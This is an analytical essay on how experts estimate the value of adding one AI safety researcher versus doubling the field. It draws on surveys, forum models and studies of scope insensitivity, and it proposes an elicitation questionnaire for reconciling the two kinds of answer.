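In a field of 1,100, adding 65 researchers is 6% growth, or about a twelfth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If those 65 researchers are worth as much as a policy improvement of 5 percentage points, doubling the field would be worth about 60 points, assuming each point is worth the same. If the next researcher is worth $125,000, doubling the field would be worth about $95 million on the same scale.

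One commenter, who admitted bias, found the results far too pessimistic about policy. The United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget, so the commenter thought improving its policy by 5% should be worth much more than 13 academics. Someone who replied mostly agreed, but pointed out that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential. If $8 million could buy a 5-point improvement, the improvement and the 13 academics should have the same price.

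Another commenter blamed the wording. The commenter thought the US government's competence on existential risk from AI was close to zero, so raising it by 5% would be easy and 32 good explanatory videos would probably do it. This treats the 5% as a relative increase, but the survey asked about percentage points. After someone quoted the survey's fuller definition, the commenter still preferred the videos but admitted to not having thought about it much.

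It's hard to say who is right about policy, but the scale turned the estimates into a comparison that more people can judge. Few people can tell whether $125,000 for a researcher is too low, but many more have an opinion about whether doubling the field would be as good as a 60-point improvement in US policy. If that equivalence sounds absurd, the respondent has overvalued the researcher, undervalued the policy, or pictured a much smaller policy change than the critics have.

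Commenters also discussed how the next researcher compares with the average one. The survey question was about a researcher in the middle of a training programme's range, not one who barely got in. One commenter noted that the blogger's rounded figure of $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding a place at MATS. Another replied that the marginal graduate is worse than the median, and that someone also has to pay for the extensive preparation participants need beforehand.

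The first commenter, who seemed to know the programme from the inside, thought the marginal participant was worth at least about 80% as much as the central one. The commenter's reasons were that mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same people, and that an extra place can let the programme take on a mentor it would otherwise have turned away. Nobody offered data on how the participants turned out. If the 80% is right, using the centre of the range overstates the value of the next trainee by at most a quarter, which is very small compared with the other uncertainties.

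Dollar prices don't show how much either group thinks a researcher reduces the risk. Suppose two respondents both answer $125,000. If one thinks that $1 million of grants removes 400 microdooms, that answer implies a researcher removes 50. If the other thinks that $1 million removes 8, the same answer implies a researcher removes 1.

### Three models in microdooms

The forum post that estimates the value of safety careers in microdooms avoids this problem by working with risk directly. Its author calls the models extremely naive and assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20%. No experts supplied the inputs. The three models, which can all start from a field of 350 people, give values of 49, 286 and 10 microdooms for one person.

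The 49 comes from a logarithmic model in which a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The number fits this formula for the total reduction from n people:

20 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

The formula gives a total risk reduction of zero for one researcher and 10.2 percentage points for 350. Adding one person to a field of 350 reduces the risk by another 49.6 microdooms (0.00496 percentage points), while doubling the field to 700 reduces it by about another 1.2 percentage points.

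In the model, the existing 350 people achieve about half of what 100,000 could. They are worth an average of 291 microdooms each, nearly six times the value of the next person. On any curve of this form, the ratio of average to marginal value is the natural logarithm of the field's size, which is 5.9 for 350 people. Because the curve starts at one researcher, going from one person to two removes 1.2 points, as much as going from 350 to 700.

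The 286 figure comes from a model of how unequal researchers are. The model assumes that 350 people have cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them did 90% of the work. Dividing 10 points by 350 gives 286 microdooms, the average for people already in the field. This is almost the same as the average in the logarithmic model, so the post's two higher figures reflect nearly the same belief about the field. They differ by a factor of six because one is a marginal value, which estimates what a newcomer adds, and the other is an average.

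In the last model, growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 points at a constant rate, so each person is worth 10.4 microdooms and doubling the field from 350 is worth 0.36 points. Reaching 10,000 takes almost five doublings, so if a logarithmic curve joined the same two endpoints, each doubling would be worth about 2.1 points and the next person 85 microdooms.

| Model | Value given per person | What it measures | Implied effect of doubling 350 |
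|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 49 microdooms | Next researcher | 1.2 points |
| Unequal researchers | 286 microdooms | Average of current researchers | None without a curve |
| Linear | 10 microdooms | Next researcher | 0.36 points |

One commenter suspected a mistake because the value of a researcher in the unequal model doesn't depend on the ideal size of the field. This is not a mistake if the model only describes work already done, but as the comment shows, readers can easily take the model for a forecast.

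The author concludes that an additional professional is worth at least one microdoom under every model. Given the inputs, that is a safe lower limit, but as an estimate it would be far too low to be consistent with the rest of the post. If the next of 350 people were worth exactly 1 microdoom, doubling the field would remove only 0.024 points, a fiftieth of what the logarithmic model gives. An expert who remembered "one microdoom" from a discussion like this and gave it as an answer would create a mismatch about as large as the one in the running example.

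### The career table and its descendant

According to Hazem, Jordan Taylor made the 2022 career table that divided the field's effect by its headcount. Taylor wanted to see how far opinions about AI would have to change before a safety career stopped looking valuable. Taylor chose the inputs, with columns for more and less sceptical readers, so the table shows what different views imply rather than what a group of experts believes.

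Dividing Taylor's 10% chance of averting disaster evenly among a field of 1,000 gives each researcher a 100-in-a-million chance of averting it. The commenter who noticed this averaging expected that a 5–10% relative cut in risk per doubling of the field would give similar but slightly smaller results. If that range is converted logarithmically, the next researcher would remove between 74 and 152 millionths of the remaining risk.

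The upper end of the commenter's estimate for a doubling doesn't fit Taylor's 10%. If 1,000 people have removed a tenth of the original risk, and the next doubling removes a tenth of what's left, the next researcher would remove 137 millionths of the original risk. That is more than the average of 100 millionths for the first 1,000, which would mean increasing returns. The commenter suggested an explanation: if disaster is likely with no safety work at all, the whole field may have a better than 10% chance of preventing it. Each person's numbers are consistent on their own, and they conflict only when a reader combines Taylor's total with the commenter's doubling.

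Another commenter in the thread objected to using any simple curve. They accepted that logarithmic returns were probably about right on average, but thought it extraordinarily hard to specify how talent turns into results. One brilliant researcher might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still be unable to make AI safe alone, while a whole organisation could. On this view, seven doublings along a standard curve might achieve very little, but the right hundredfold increase in talent might succeed.

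This is a good objection to extending the curve over seven doublings. The curve implies that those doublings, at 5–10% each, would remove between 30% and 52% of the risk, whoever the new people were and however they organised themselves. The objection matters less for estimating the next researcher's value from a single doubling, because even quite different curves give similar answers there. Someone who thinks that only certain configurations of people would work can still estimate the chance that one more person completes one.

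Like the 2015 tool, the calculator Hazem built in 2026 starts from an answer to the doubling question and works out the value of one career. Its default answer is 5%, the lower end of the 5–10% suggested in that comment four years earlier, which contained the only framework for tractability Hazem found. The figure was one commenter's suggestion, not a measurement or a survey result.

If AI risk is 0.75%, the level Hazem first used, a 5% relative cut per doubling lowers it by 0.04 percentage points. The newcomer's 1.7 years of average-quality work, out of 15,000 years in total, then remove 0.06 microdooms. At the forecasting group's actual estimate of 25%, a doubling removes 1.25 percentage points and the newcomer removes 2.1 microdooms. If only 30% of the newcomer's work is additional, the two microdoom figures fall to 0.02 and 0.6.

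The mistake in the risk estimate lowered both answers by a factor of 33. Both were far too low by the group's own reckoning, but they were still consistent with each other, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake.

Hazem reports the results as equivalent donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, with a default of $5.1 million a year. Halving the risk from 0.75% to 0.38% lowers this to about $2.5 million, as it should. Lowering the cut per doubling from 5% to 3% should reduce the default to about $3 million, because the benefit is nearly proportional to the cut, but Hazem gives $1 million. Either one of the figures is wrong or the calculator does something the post doesn't describe.

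A member of the forecasting group wrote that their own independent estimate was in about the same range as the calculator's with the corrected risk. This is somewhat reassuring about the arithmetic, but less so about the 5% value for tractability, since the member didn't explain where their own came from.

The corrected version of Hazem's model and the logarithmic microdoom model give nearly the same estimate for doubling the field, at 1.25 and 1.2 percentage points respectively. For adding one researcher, their estimates differ by a factor of 24, at 2.1 and 49.6 microdooms. Nearly all of that gap comes from the newcomer's share of the effort, which is one person in 350 in the microdoom model and 1.7 researcher-years out of 15,000, or about one part in 8,800, in Hazem's. Both results could therefore be consistent with the same view of how much safety research helps.

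### More or fewer resources

The 59 AI safety leaders who shared their answers from the 2026 summit are better placed than any of these groups, but they gave much less information about added effort. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), their average answer was −0.14 for resources to prevent takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to take over. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more work on preventing people from using AI to take over.

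People with a median risk estimate of 25% can consistently lean towards spending less on misaligned AI, because the next researcher may add little if a lot of people already work on the problem or if more work wouldn't help. Those who imagined dividing a fixed budget would also have to take resources from other causes to spend more on this one. For them, an answer of "less" means only that the next researcher would do more good elsewhere, which could be true whether that researcher removes 50 microdooms or 1.

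The average of −0.14 also combines opposing views. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The average could therefore be near zero even if no individual respondent was undecided.

Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. This group might therefore give a higher answer to a question about doubling "total AI safety effort" than to one about doubling the number of technical researchers, though a ranking can't show how much higher.

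The attendees came by invitation to a summit on existential risk. One commenter thought the organisers had selected heavily for a cluster of views that covered perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees held a wide range of views. Their risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Both claims can be true, since people who agree about which problems matter may still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

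In an older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 44 people working on AI risk estimated the risk that comes from doing too little technical safety research. That risk is the most that extra research could remove. Among 19 technical and strategy researchers at five leading organisations, 11 put it above 10%. These estimates don't show how much doubling the field would help, because all 11 could consistently believe that it would remove 2 percentage points or only 0.02.

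### Disagreement and inconsistency

The risk estimates at the summit vary enough to create a mismatch even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose everyone there thinks that doubling a field of 1,000 would remove a tenth of the risk. The person with the lowest risk estimate expects a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, and the person with the highest expects 9.5. On a relative curve, they value the next researcher at 7.6 and 144 microdooms respectively. If the optimist is asked about one researcher and the pessimist about a doubling, the mismatch between their answers will be a factor of 19.

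Comparing different surveys carries the same risk. The $2.5 million figure from 2018 and the $125,000 figure from the grantmaking survey came from different groups who had different kinds of researcher in mind, so the twentyfold gap is not evidence that anyone holds both views.

Group medians are more informative when the same people answer both questions about the same field. If everyone's answers fitted a logarithmic curve, the usual conversion would turn one median into the other. A large gap between the converted median and the other median would show that at least some people's answers don't fit the curve.

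Matching medians prove much less, because errors can cancel. Imagine three experts on a field of 1,000:

| Expert | Doubling answer | One-researcher answer | Doubling effect implied by the one-researcher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 28.8 microdooms | 2 points |
| B | 1.5 points | 21.6 microdooms | 1.5 points |
| C | 2 points | 14.4 microdooms | 1 point |

The medians are 1.5 points and 21.6 microdooms, which agree perfectly, even though A and C are each off by a factor of two. The medians in the 2017 survey also agree closely, but individual answers there could be inconsistent in the same way.

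In two of the surveys, each respondent's answers can be compared with each other. Rethink Priorities found that the median ratio between a hire's lifetime value to the community and their value to the organisation was about 5, for both junior and senior hires. The blogger behind the grantmaking survey published the raw answers without names, and a commenter who analysed them found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too. Answers about outreach and technical research clustered in the same way. Random guessing wouldn't produce that pattern, so the answers seem to reflect real opinions. But someone who consistently favours technical research can still greatly undervalue one researcher relative to a thousand, and the survey had no question about a thousand researchers.

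## Why one person's two answers may disagree

The expert in the running example valued doubling the field at 2 percentage points and adding one researcher at 1 microdoom. The first answer is 20,000 times the second, but under logarithmic returns it should be only 693 times as large. So the expert has exaggerated the difference between one researcher and a thousand, whereas the best-known mistake people make about quantities is to understate such differences.

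### Answers that hardly change with quantity

In a study reported in 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some people read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people imagine one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and name a sum that expresses their feelings about it, which barely depend on the number of birds.

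Kahneman and colleagues collect similar results from other surveys:

| What people would pay for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100-fold | 10% |
| Protecting wilderness areas in four US states | 57-fold | 28% |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries in the UK | 3-fold | 29% |
| Reducing deaths from chlorinated drinking water | 600-fold | 4-fold |

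If an expert's estimates were as insensitive to quantity as the payments for safer water, doubling a field of 1,000 would seem only about four times as valuable as adding one person. If the doubling were worth 2 points, the added person would be worth about half a point, or 5,000 microdooms. At a 20% risk, that is six times the maximum under any curve with diminishing returns. Insensitivity to quantity therefore makes the one-researcher answer too high relative to the doubling answer, whereas in the running example it is too low.

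Kemp and Maxwell's study of oil spills off Alaska comes closer to the two questions. When people considered protection from the spills on its own, they would pay $85 for it. When they first decided what to pay for environmental protection in general and then divided that sum among programmes, they gave 29 cents to protection from the spills. Valuing one researcher directly and then as a share of a doubling is a similar exercise. The study suggests that the two methods can give answers nearly 300-fold apart, but again the direct answer was higher.

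Economists dispute how common this problem is. Exxon commissioned the bird study expecting litigation over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Critics of such surveys said that few tests with separate groups existed apart from Exxon's and Kahneman's, but *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a defence of the method, counts more than 30 others. Kahneman and colleagues reply that one apparent success had a basic flaw. It compared the value of restoring two obscure species of fish with that of restoring the same fish plus peregrine falcons and bald eagles. People may have offered more for the second group because they like eagles, whether or not they noticed that it included more species.

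People take quantity into account more when they see both quantities. In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, separate groups said they would give about $15 towards a Christmas present for one poor child and $18 towards presents for 20. People who answered for one child first and then for all 20 said they would give more for the 20. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the experiment twice and found the same effect, though it was smaller. Simmons's separate groups also distinguished between one child and 20, so the original study may have overstated how insensitive people are to the number of children.

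People can notice that a group is larger without knowing how much larger their answer should be. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four studies, with 2,045 participants, in which people decided how much to donate to one individual before deciding for a group. They gave more to the group, but the amount didn't rise with the group's size. In a fifth study, which asked about willingness to pay instead of donations, the amounts did rise with quantity. An expert who sees both questions together might likewise give a higher answer for doubling the field than for adding one person, but still get the ratio very wrong.

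These respondents were members of the public putting hypothetical prices on good causes, and such prices may mostly measure approval. Kahneman and Ritov had 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judge 37 public issues. Some said what they would pay, while others rated importance, political support or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. All four measures ranked the issues in much the same order. An expert estimating a probability is at least trying to answer a factual question, but an expert who strongly supports safety research may also be expressing that support.

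There is some evidence that practice at forecasting helps. Barbara Mellers and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave 15% and 24%, even though each person saw only one of the periods. Ordinary forecasters did unusually badly on this question, and on others they took some account of the length of time.

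Thinking in proportions can lower an expert's answer about adding one researcher. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk. In one comparison, described by the Australian Psychological Society, people were more willing to help 1,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than 1,500 in a camp of 250,000. An expert who thinks this way may dismiss one researcher in a thousand as too few to matter.

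The two answers conflict when an expert treats a share of the risk as nothing because it is small. A reduction of 29 microdooms, for example, is about 0.014% of a 20% risk, which is easy to ignore. Thinking in proportions doesn't cause the conflict by itself, since both answers are shares of the same risk. It can also be reasonable, because under logarithmic returns a newcomer achieves more in a small field than in a large one.

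### Percentages and "1 in X"

People usually state the effect of doubling the field in percentage points and the effect of one researcher as a number of chances in a million, and this difference in format may matter a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for experts and superforecasters. It also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Its research director describes the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

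The public's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The institute then gave the same people eight or ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again for their estimates, this time in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

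In a later version, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of examples. Several people then gave AI extinction whatever probability was now the lowest on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether they had misjudged the risk or only wanted to say that it was very low. If they only wanted to say it was very low, their numbers are a poor measure of how low they thought it was.

The researchers added the examples and changed the format at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The format alone can mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is higher than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. An expert who wants to raise an estimate of one researcher's value from "1 in 500,000" has to lower the second number, which is easy to get wrong.

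What seems like a small number also depends on the format. Someone who thinks doubling the field would have a small effect might say one percentage point, and someone who thinks one researcher would have a small effect might say one in a million, or one microdoom. But in a field of 1,000 with logarithmic returns, if doubling is worth one point, the next researcher is worth 14 microdooms, so the second answer is 14 times smaller than the first implies. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the running mismatch, and it can arise without any unusual belief about AI safety.

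When people think in percentages, they can evidently call a 15% chance "low". Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction. When asked whether she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. One guess doesn't establish a general pattern, but it shows how an expert who starts at 1 microdoom could move up after seeing a few comparisons.

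The institute had not tried the "1 in X" experiment on experts or superforecasters when the interview came out in September 2024. AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines the 5% median in its own survey of AI researchers. If someone's true estimate were 0.0001% and they felt they had to enter a whole number, they would presumably enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it's hard to believe they all meant a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't, although the first group had probably come across more examples of unlikely events.

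These are good reasons to trust a researcher's estimate of the *total* risk more than the public's. They are weaker reasons to trust a researcher's estimate of what one more person is worth, because many experts have a settled view on whether the risk is nearer 5% or 50%, but few have ever had to decide whether one colleague removes one millionth of it or fifty millionths. Even if experts are far less easily swayed than the public, a 29-fold effect would be enough to produce the mismatch in the running example.

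Quantitative training may not stop people from misjudging small probabilities. In a 1948 experiment by Preston and Baratta, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, as students did. Overestimating low probabilities would raise an expert's estimate of what one added researcher is worth, though the probabilities in the experiment were far larger than one in a million.

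### The average in place of the marginal

Some people answer the one-researcher question by working out what the typical existing researcher has achieved, as the prospective safety researcher with the 10% estimate did. People make the same substitution when spending their own money. Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, studied Californian households on either side of a border between two electricity companies. Both companies charged more per unit as a household used more, but on different schedules. The households responded to the average price, even though a household deciding whether to run the air conditioning should care about the price of the next unit.

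In *Measuring "Schmeduling"*, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) found something similar with income tax. They paid Americans for accurate forecasts of the tax due at various incomes, and estimated that 43% of people applied their own average rate to every income. The rate on the next dollar is usually higher than the average rate, so these people underestimate the tax on a pay rise.

With research, by contrast, an expert who gave the average contribution would usually make the one-researcher answer too high, because the average is usually higher than what one more researcher would add. In the logarithmic microdoom model it was nearly six times as high, so the answer would be too high by that factor.

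Dividing the effect of a *future* doubling evenly among the newcomers makes the answer only slightly too low, so neither average explains an answer of 1 microdoom. Many of the ordinary consumers and taxpayers in these studies had probably never looked closely at the schedule, but an AI safety expert has none to look at.

### Rounding one person down to nothing

An expert may believe that doubling the field would help and still feel that one more person would make no difference. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines this kind of reasoning by imagining many thirsty, wounded men in a desert and an equal number of helpers with a pint of water each. The helpers pour their water into a cart, which is driven to the men and shared among them. One helper's pint gives each man perhaps an extra drop, which he may not notice. But together the helpers relieve everyone's thirst, so it would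 be strange to conclude that none of them did any good. Parfit calls it a mistake to think that an effect can't matter morally because nobody can perceive it.

Shelly Kagan defends a reply based on expected value in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If many small contributions add up to something people notice, then at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. Nobody knows which one, so each contribution is worth its small chance of making a large difference, as in Cotton-Barratt's threshold model.

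Julia Nefsky objected that there may be no such point. Taking one grain at a time from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, but it's hard to accept that one particular grain made the difference. Mark Budolfson objected that even where there is a threshold, an individual's chance of reaching it can be far below average. If a shop regularly throws away unsold chickens, one customer who stops buying them will probably have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises.

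Nefsky's objection seems weaker for AI catastrophe than for thirst. The extra researcher changes the chance of a catastrophe rather than making it imperceptibly milder, and a probability can change by a millionth even if no one can notice. Budolfson's objection still applies. An expert who knew of a bottleneck that makes the next researcher useless could defend an answer near zero, as long as some later newcomers are worth more.

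Multiplying the chance by the number of people affected makes the effect of rounding clearer. With a world population of about 8 billion, one microdoom of extinction risk is 8,000 deaths in expectation, and 29 microdooms is about 230,000. The estimate should be an average over all the possible results of hiring one researcher, including the rare ones in which that person's work matters. Someone who pictures only the most likely result will correctly picture no effect on whether humanity survives, but that result is not the average.

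Some AI experts give all-or-nothing answers to questions about changes in effort. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs, including researcher effort and funding (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). For every input, more people than expected answered 0%, meaning no difference, or 100%, meaning all progress would have been lost. Grace and colleagues suspect that many respondents misunderstood the question, though someone could believe that the second half of the world's AI researchers added nothing, or that the first half would have achieved nothing alone.

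This halving question was put to real experts, though it was about progress in AI rather than AI safety. If experts have trouble estimating the effect of halving a field, they are unlikely to find it easier to estimate the effect of changing it by a thousandth. Even skilled forecasters sometimes round. In the 2022 tournament, a few superforecasters put some extinction risks at exactly zero.

### Different pictures of the same words

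An expert's two answers may also disagree because each question brings different people to mind. Kahneman and colleagues explain the bird study by saying that people judge a group by imagining a typical member. If experts do the same here, their answers depend on whom they imagine. An expert asked about one more researcher might imagine the best person they have ever hired, or a nervous graduate in a first job. When asked about doubling the field, the same expert might imagine a well-run expansion with good mentors, or a thousand newcomers with nowhere to work.

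A person's answer also depends on what comparisons come to mind. Most people would call a small car small and a bald eagle big, because they compare the car with other cars and the eagle with other birds. Kahneman and colleagues report a preliminary test with two public problems, damage to coral reefs and an increase in a type of bone marrow cancer among older people. When people considered a problem alone or first, the average importance rating was 3.78 for the reefs and 3.24 for the cancer. When they considered it second, the average was 3.62 for the reefs and 4.26 for the cancer. The cancer seemed less important when compared with other threats to public health than when compared with reef damage.

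An expert may compare one researcher with other people the field could hire, but compare a doubling with other things that might reduce the risk, such as a treaty. A competent but ordinary researcher looks unimpressive next to other possible hires, while a doubling could look large or small depending on what the expert thinks of treaties.

Seeing the questions together helps only if the expert pictures the single researcher as one of the thousand. Some experiments on charitable giving found that asking people about one recipient before asking about a group made them more willing to help the group if the recipient belonged to it, and less willing if the recipient didn't.

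An expert's two answers can both be right if the expert pictures a different situation for each question. Suppose the expert's doubling consists of average researchers who stay for ten years, and the next such researcher is worth 28.8 microdooms. For the one-researcher question, the expert imagines a new graduate who is 30% as productive, stays for four years, and takes a job that someone else would probably have filled, so that only 30% of the work is additional. Multiplying 28.8 by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gives 1.04 microdooms, which explains the whole mismatch in the running example.

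An expert might instead picture someone five times as productive as the average, who would be worth about 144 microdooms. If the same expert imagines a doubling made up of average researchers, they will seem to overvalue the individual. Such differences in productivity and length of stay are ordinary, so they are a more likely explanation for a large mismatch than a strange view about returns.

### How far wording moves AI researchers

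The strongest evidence about experts comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, because its respondents had all published at leading AI venues. One of its comparisons closely resembles the two questions, since it used two kinds of question to estimate a single curve. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

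People asked how likely it was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within a fixed number of years gave answers that implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability put the 50% point at 17 years. Earlier rounds of the survey found a gap in the same direction, so it's unlikely to be chance. Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

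The survey also asked about occupations. With both versions of the timing question combined, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

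Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions rather than from a mistake. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to go. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question said to ignore this. Two loosely worded questions, one about adding a researcher and one about doubling the field, would differ in similar small ways.

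The effects are still much smaller than the one in the public "1 in X" experiment, and a factor of two or four would hardly matter for an estimate as uncertain as a researcher's value. But these effects come from questions about dates and everyday percentages, so they are weak evidence of how the same researchers would handle millionths.

On extinction, AI researchers' answers were much less sensitive to wording. Each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

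| What would cause it | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Nearly everyone answered a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, and the median was also 5%. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust. Wording also made no detectable difference when respondents were asked how much priority society should give safety research, although some saw a definition of it that included work on bias in AI models and others saw one that didn't.

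The answers on extinction agree less than they seem to. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI systems was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though it can't be more probable, since losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The medians with and without a 100-year limit may match because researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or because they paid little attention to the limit. All of the questions asked for percentages, so agreement among them can't show whether AI researchers would give the same answers if asked for "1 in X".

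## Asking both questions and reconciling the answers

To find out whether an expert's two answers conflict, an interviewer has to ask the same expert both questions and then show them the arithmetic. Nobody seems to have built a procedure for this pair of questions, but risk analysts have collected numbers from experts for decades and have formal protocols for doing so.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, discuss three protocols that analysts have used in more than a hundred commissioned studies. In Cooke's method, experts answer privately and never see each other's numbers, and the analyst combines the answers mathematically. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, discuss the results, and then answer privately again. In SHELF, the group discusses its initial answers and tries to agree on a single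 distribution. All three begin with private answers and written reasons so that nobody defers to the most forceful expert.

IDEA suits this problem best because it records each person's answers before and after feedback. Hanea and colleagues point out that it's hard to know whether the feedback helped anyone without a second set of individual answers.

The best way to elicit expert judgments is still unsettled. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation*, a review aimed at health-care decisions, found that existing guidelines often disagree and that almost none of the choices they cover has good empirical evidence behind it.

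### The questionnaire

1. Write down the baseline: how many people, who counts, over what period, and whether mentors and computing power grow with the field.
2. Ask for the current risk, assuming the safety work that people already expect to happen.
3. Ask how the risk would change if the field were half as large, twice as large, 10% larger and one person larger. Put these four questions in random order and ask for a sentence of reasoning with each.
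4. Show the expert some reference probabilities and let them change any answer, but keep the originals.
5. Work out what each answer implies about the next researcher.
6. Show the expert their own implied values, all in the same unit, and nobody else's.
7. Ask which answer they would revise, and why. "None of them" has to be an acceptable reply.
8. Record the new answers beside the old ones.

The halving question should describe a field that had only ever grown to half its current size, because an expert who imagines half of today's staff losing their jobs tomorrow will also count the harm from the disruption.

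If an expert's answers about doubling the field and adding one person conflict, asking about a 10% increase helps to locate the mistake, because the answer will usually be consistent with one of the other two. In a field of 1,000, a 10% increase means 100 more people, which on a logarithmic curve is worth about 14% of a doubling.

Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe, they would use only the best guess in calculations. The other two values are meant to make experts think about how they could be wrong, an idea Hanea and colleagues call sensible but insufficiently tested. They also pass on advice that 20 questions is reasonable for one day, so a questionnaire of this length leaves time for practice.

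Reference probabilities are risky, since a list of rare events can drag answers down. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter suggested testing this with a list of fairly common events in "1 in X" form, such as a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, against a list of rare ones in percentages. Until someone runs that test, it seems safest to use a scale that covers the whole range evenly. Runs of heads from a fair coin do this, and they carry no emotional weight:

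| Heads in a row | Percentage | Odds | Microdooms, if this were a fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 1 in 64 | 15,600 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 15 | 0.003% | 1 in 33,000 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.001 |

The last row is there because some people pick the lowest item on a list when they only mean "very unlikely".

An organiser with time for another question could ask for the ratio directly, meaning how many times as much doubling the field would achieve as adding one person. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites research in which probabilities derived from relative judgements had an advantage over direct estimates. The ratio is also easy to check. With 1,000 researchers, it should be about 693 if returns are logarithmic, and it can't be more than 1,000 if returns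 diminish.

### Does feedback improve the answers?

Experts can contradict themselves when they compare the same things in more than one way. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) had six researchers compare the value of 15 pieces of research, two at a time. Multiplying one participant's answers along a chain of three comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. For another pair in the results, the ratio was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

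The participants spent only an hour or two on the task, and NunoSempere thinks more time would have made them more consistent. The post proposes that in future each participant should make their own estimates roughly consistent with one another before talking to the other participants. Steps 6 and 7 above follow that order.

The order matters because feedback about a group's answers can lead its members to agree without adding to what they know. In the Delphi method, where a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, agreement is often the aim. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes feedback between rounds as a way to help panellists reach it. Organisers may show them the group's median and spread, their own previous answer, or comments from people whose ratings were unusually high or low. In one Delphi study, *Consensus on Integrated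 Care for Older People Among Dutch Experts*, the organisers told participants how far the panel agreed on each item, but noted earlier evidence that this information affects how much consensus a panel later reaches.

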